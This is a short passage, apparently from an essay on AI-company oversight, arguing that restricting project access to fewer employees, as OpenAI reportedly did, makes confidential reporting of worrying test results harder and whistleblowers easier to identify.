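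Companies may respond to leaks by telling their own staff less. OpenAI has restricted some projects to approved employees, who may discuss them only with each other. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened these controls, mainly out of fear of foreign spies rather than leaks by employees. Such limits also make confidential reporting harder. If a company cuts the number of people who see a worrying test result from 40 to 8, fewer people can report it. A manager who guesses at random which of them talked to the Attorney General also has a one in eight chance of being right, instead of one in 40.
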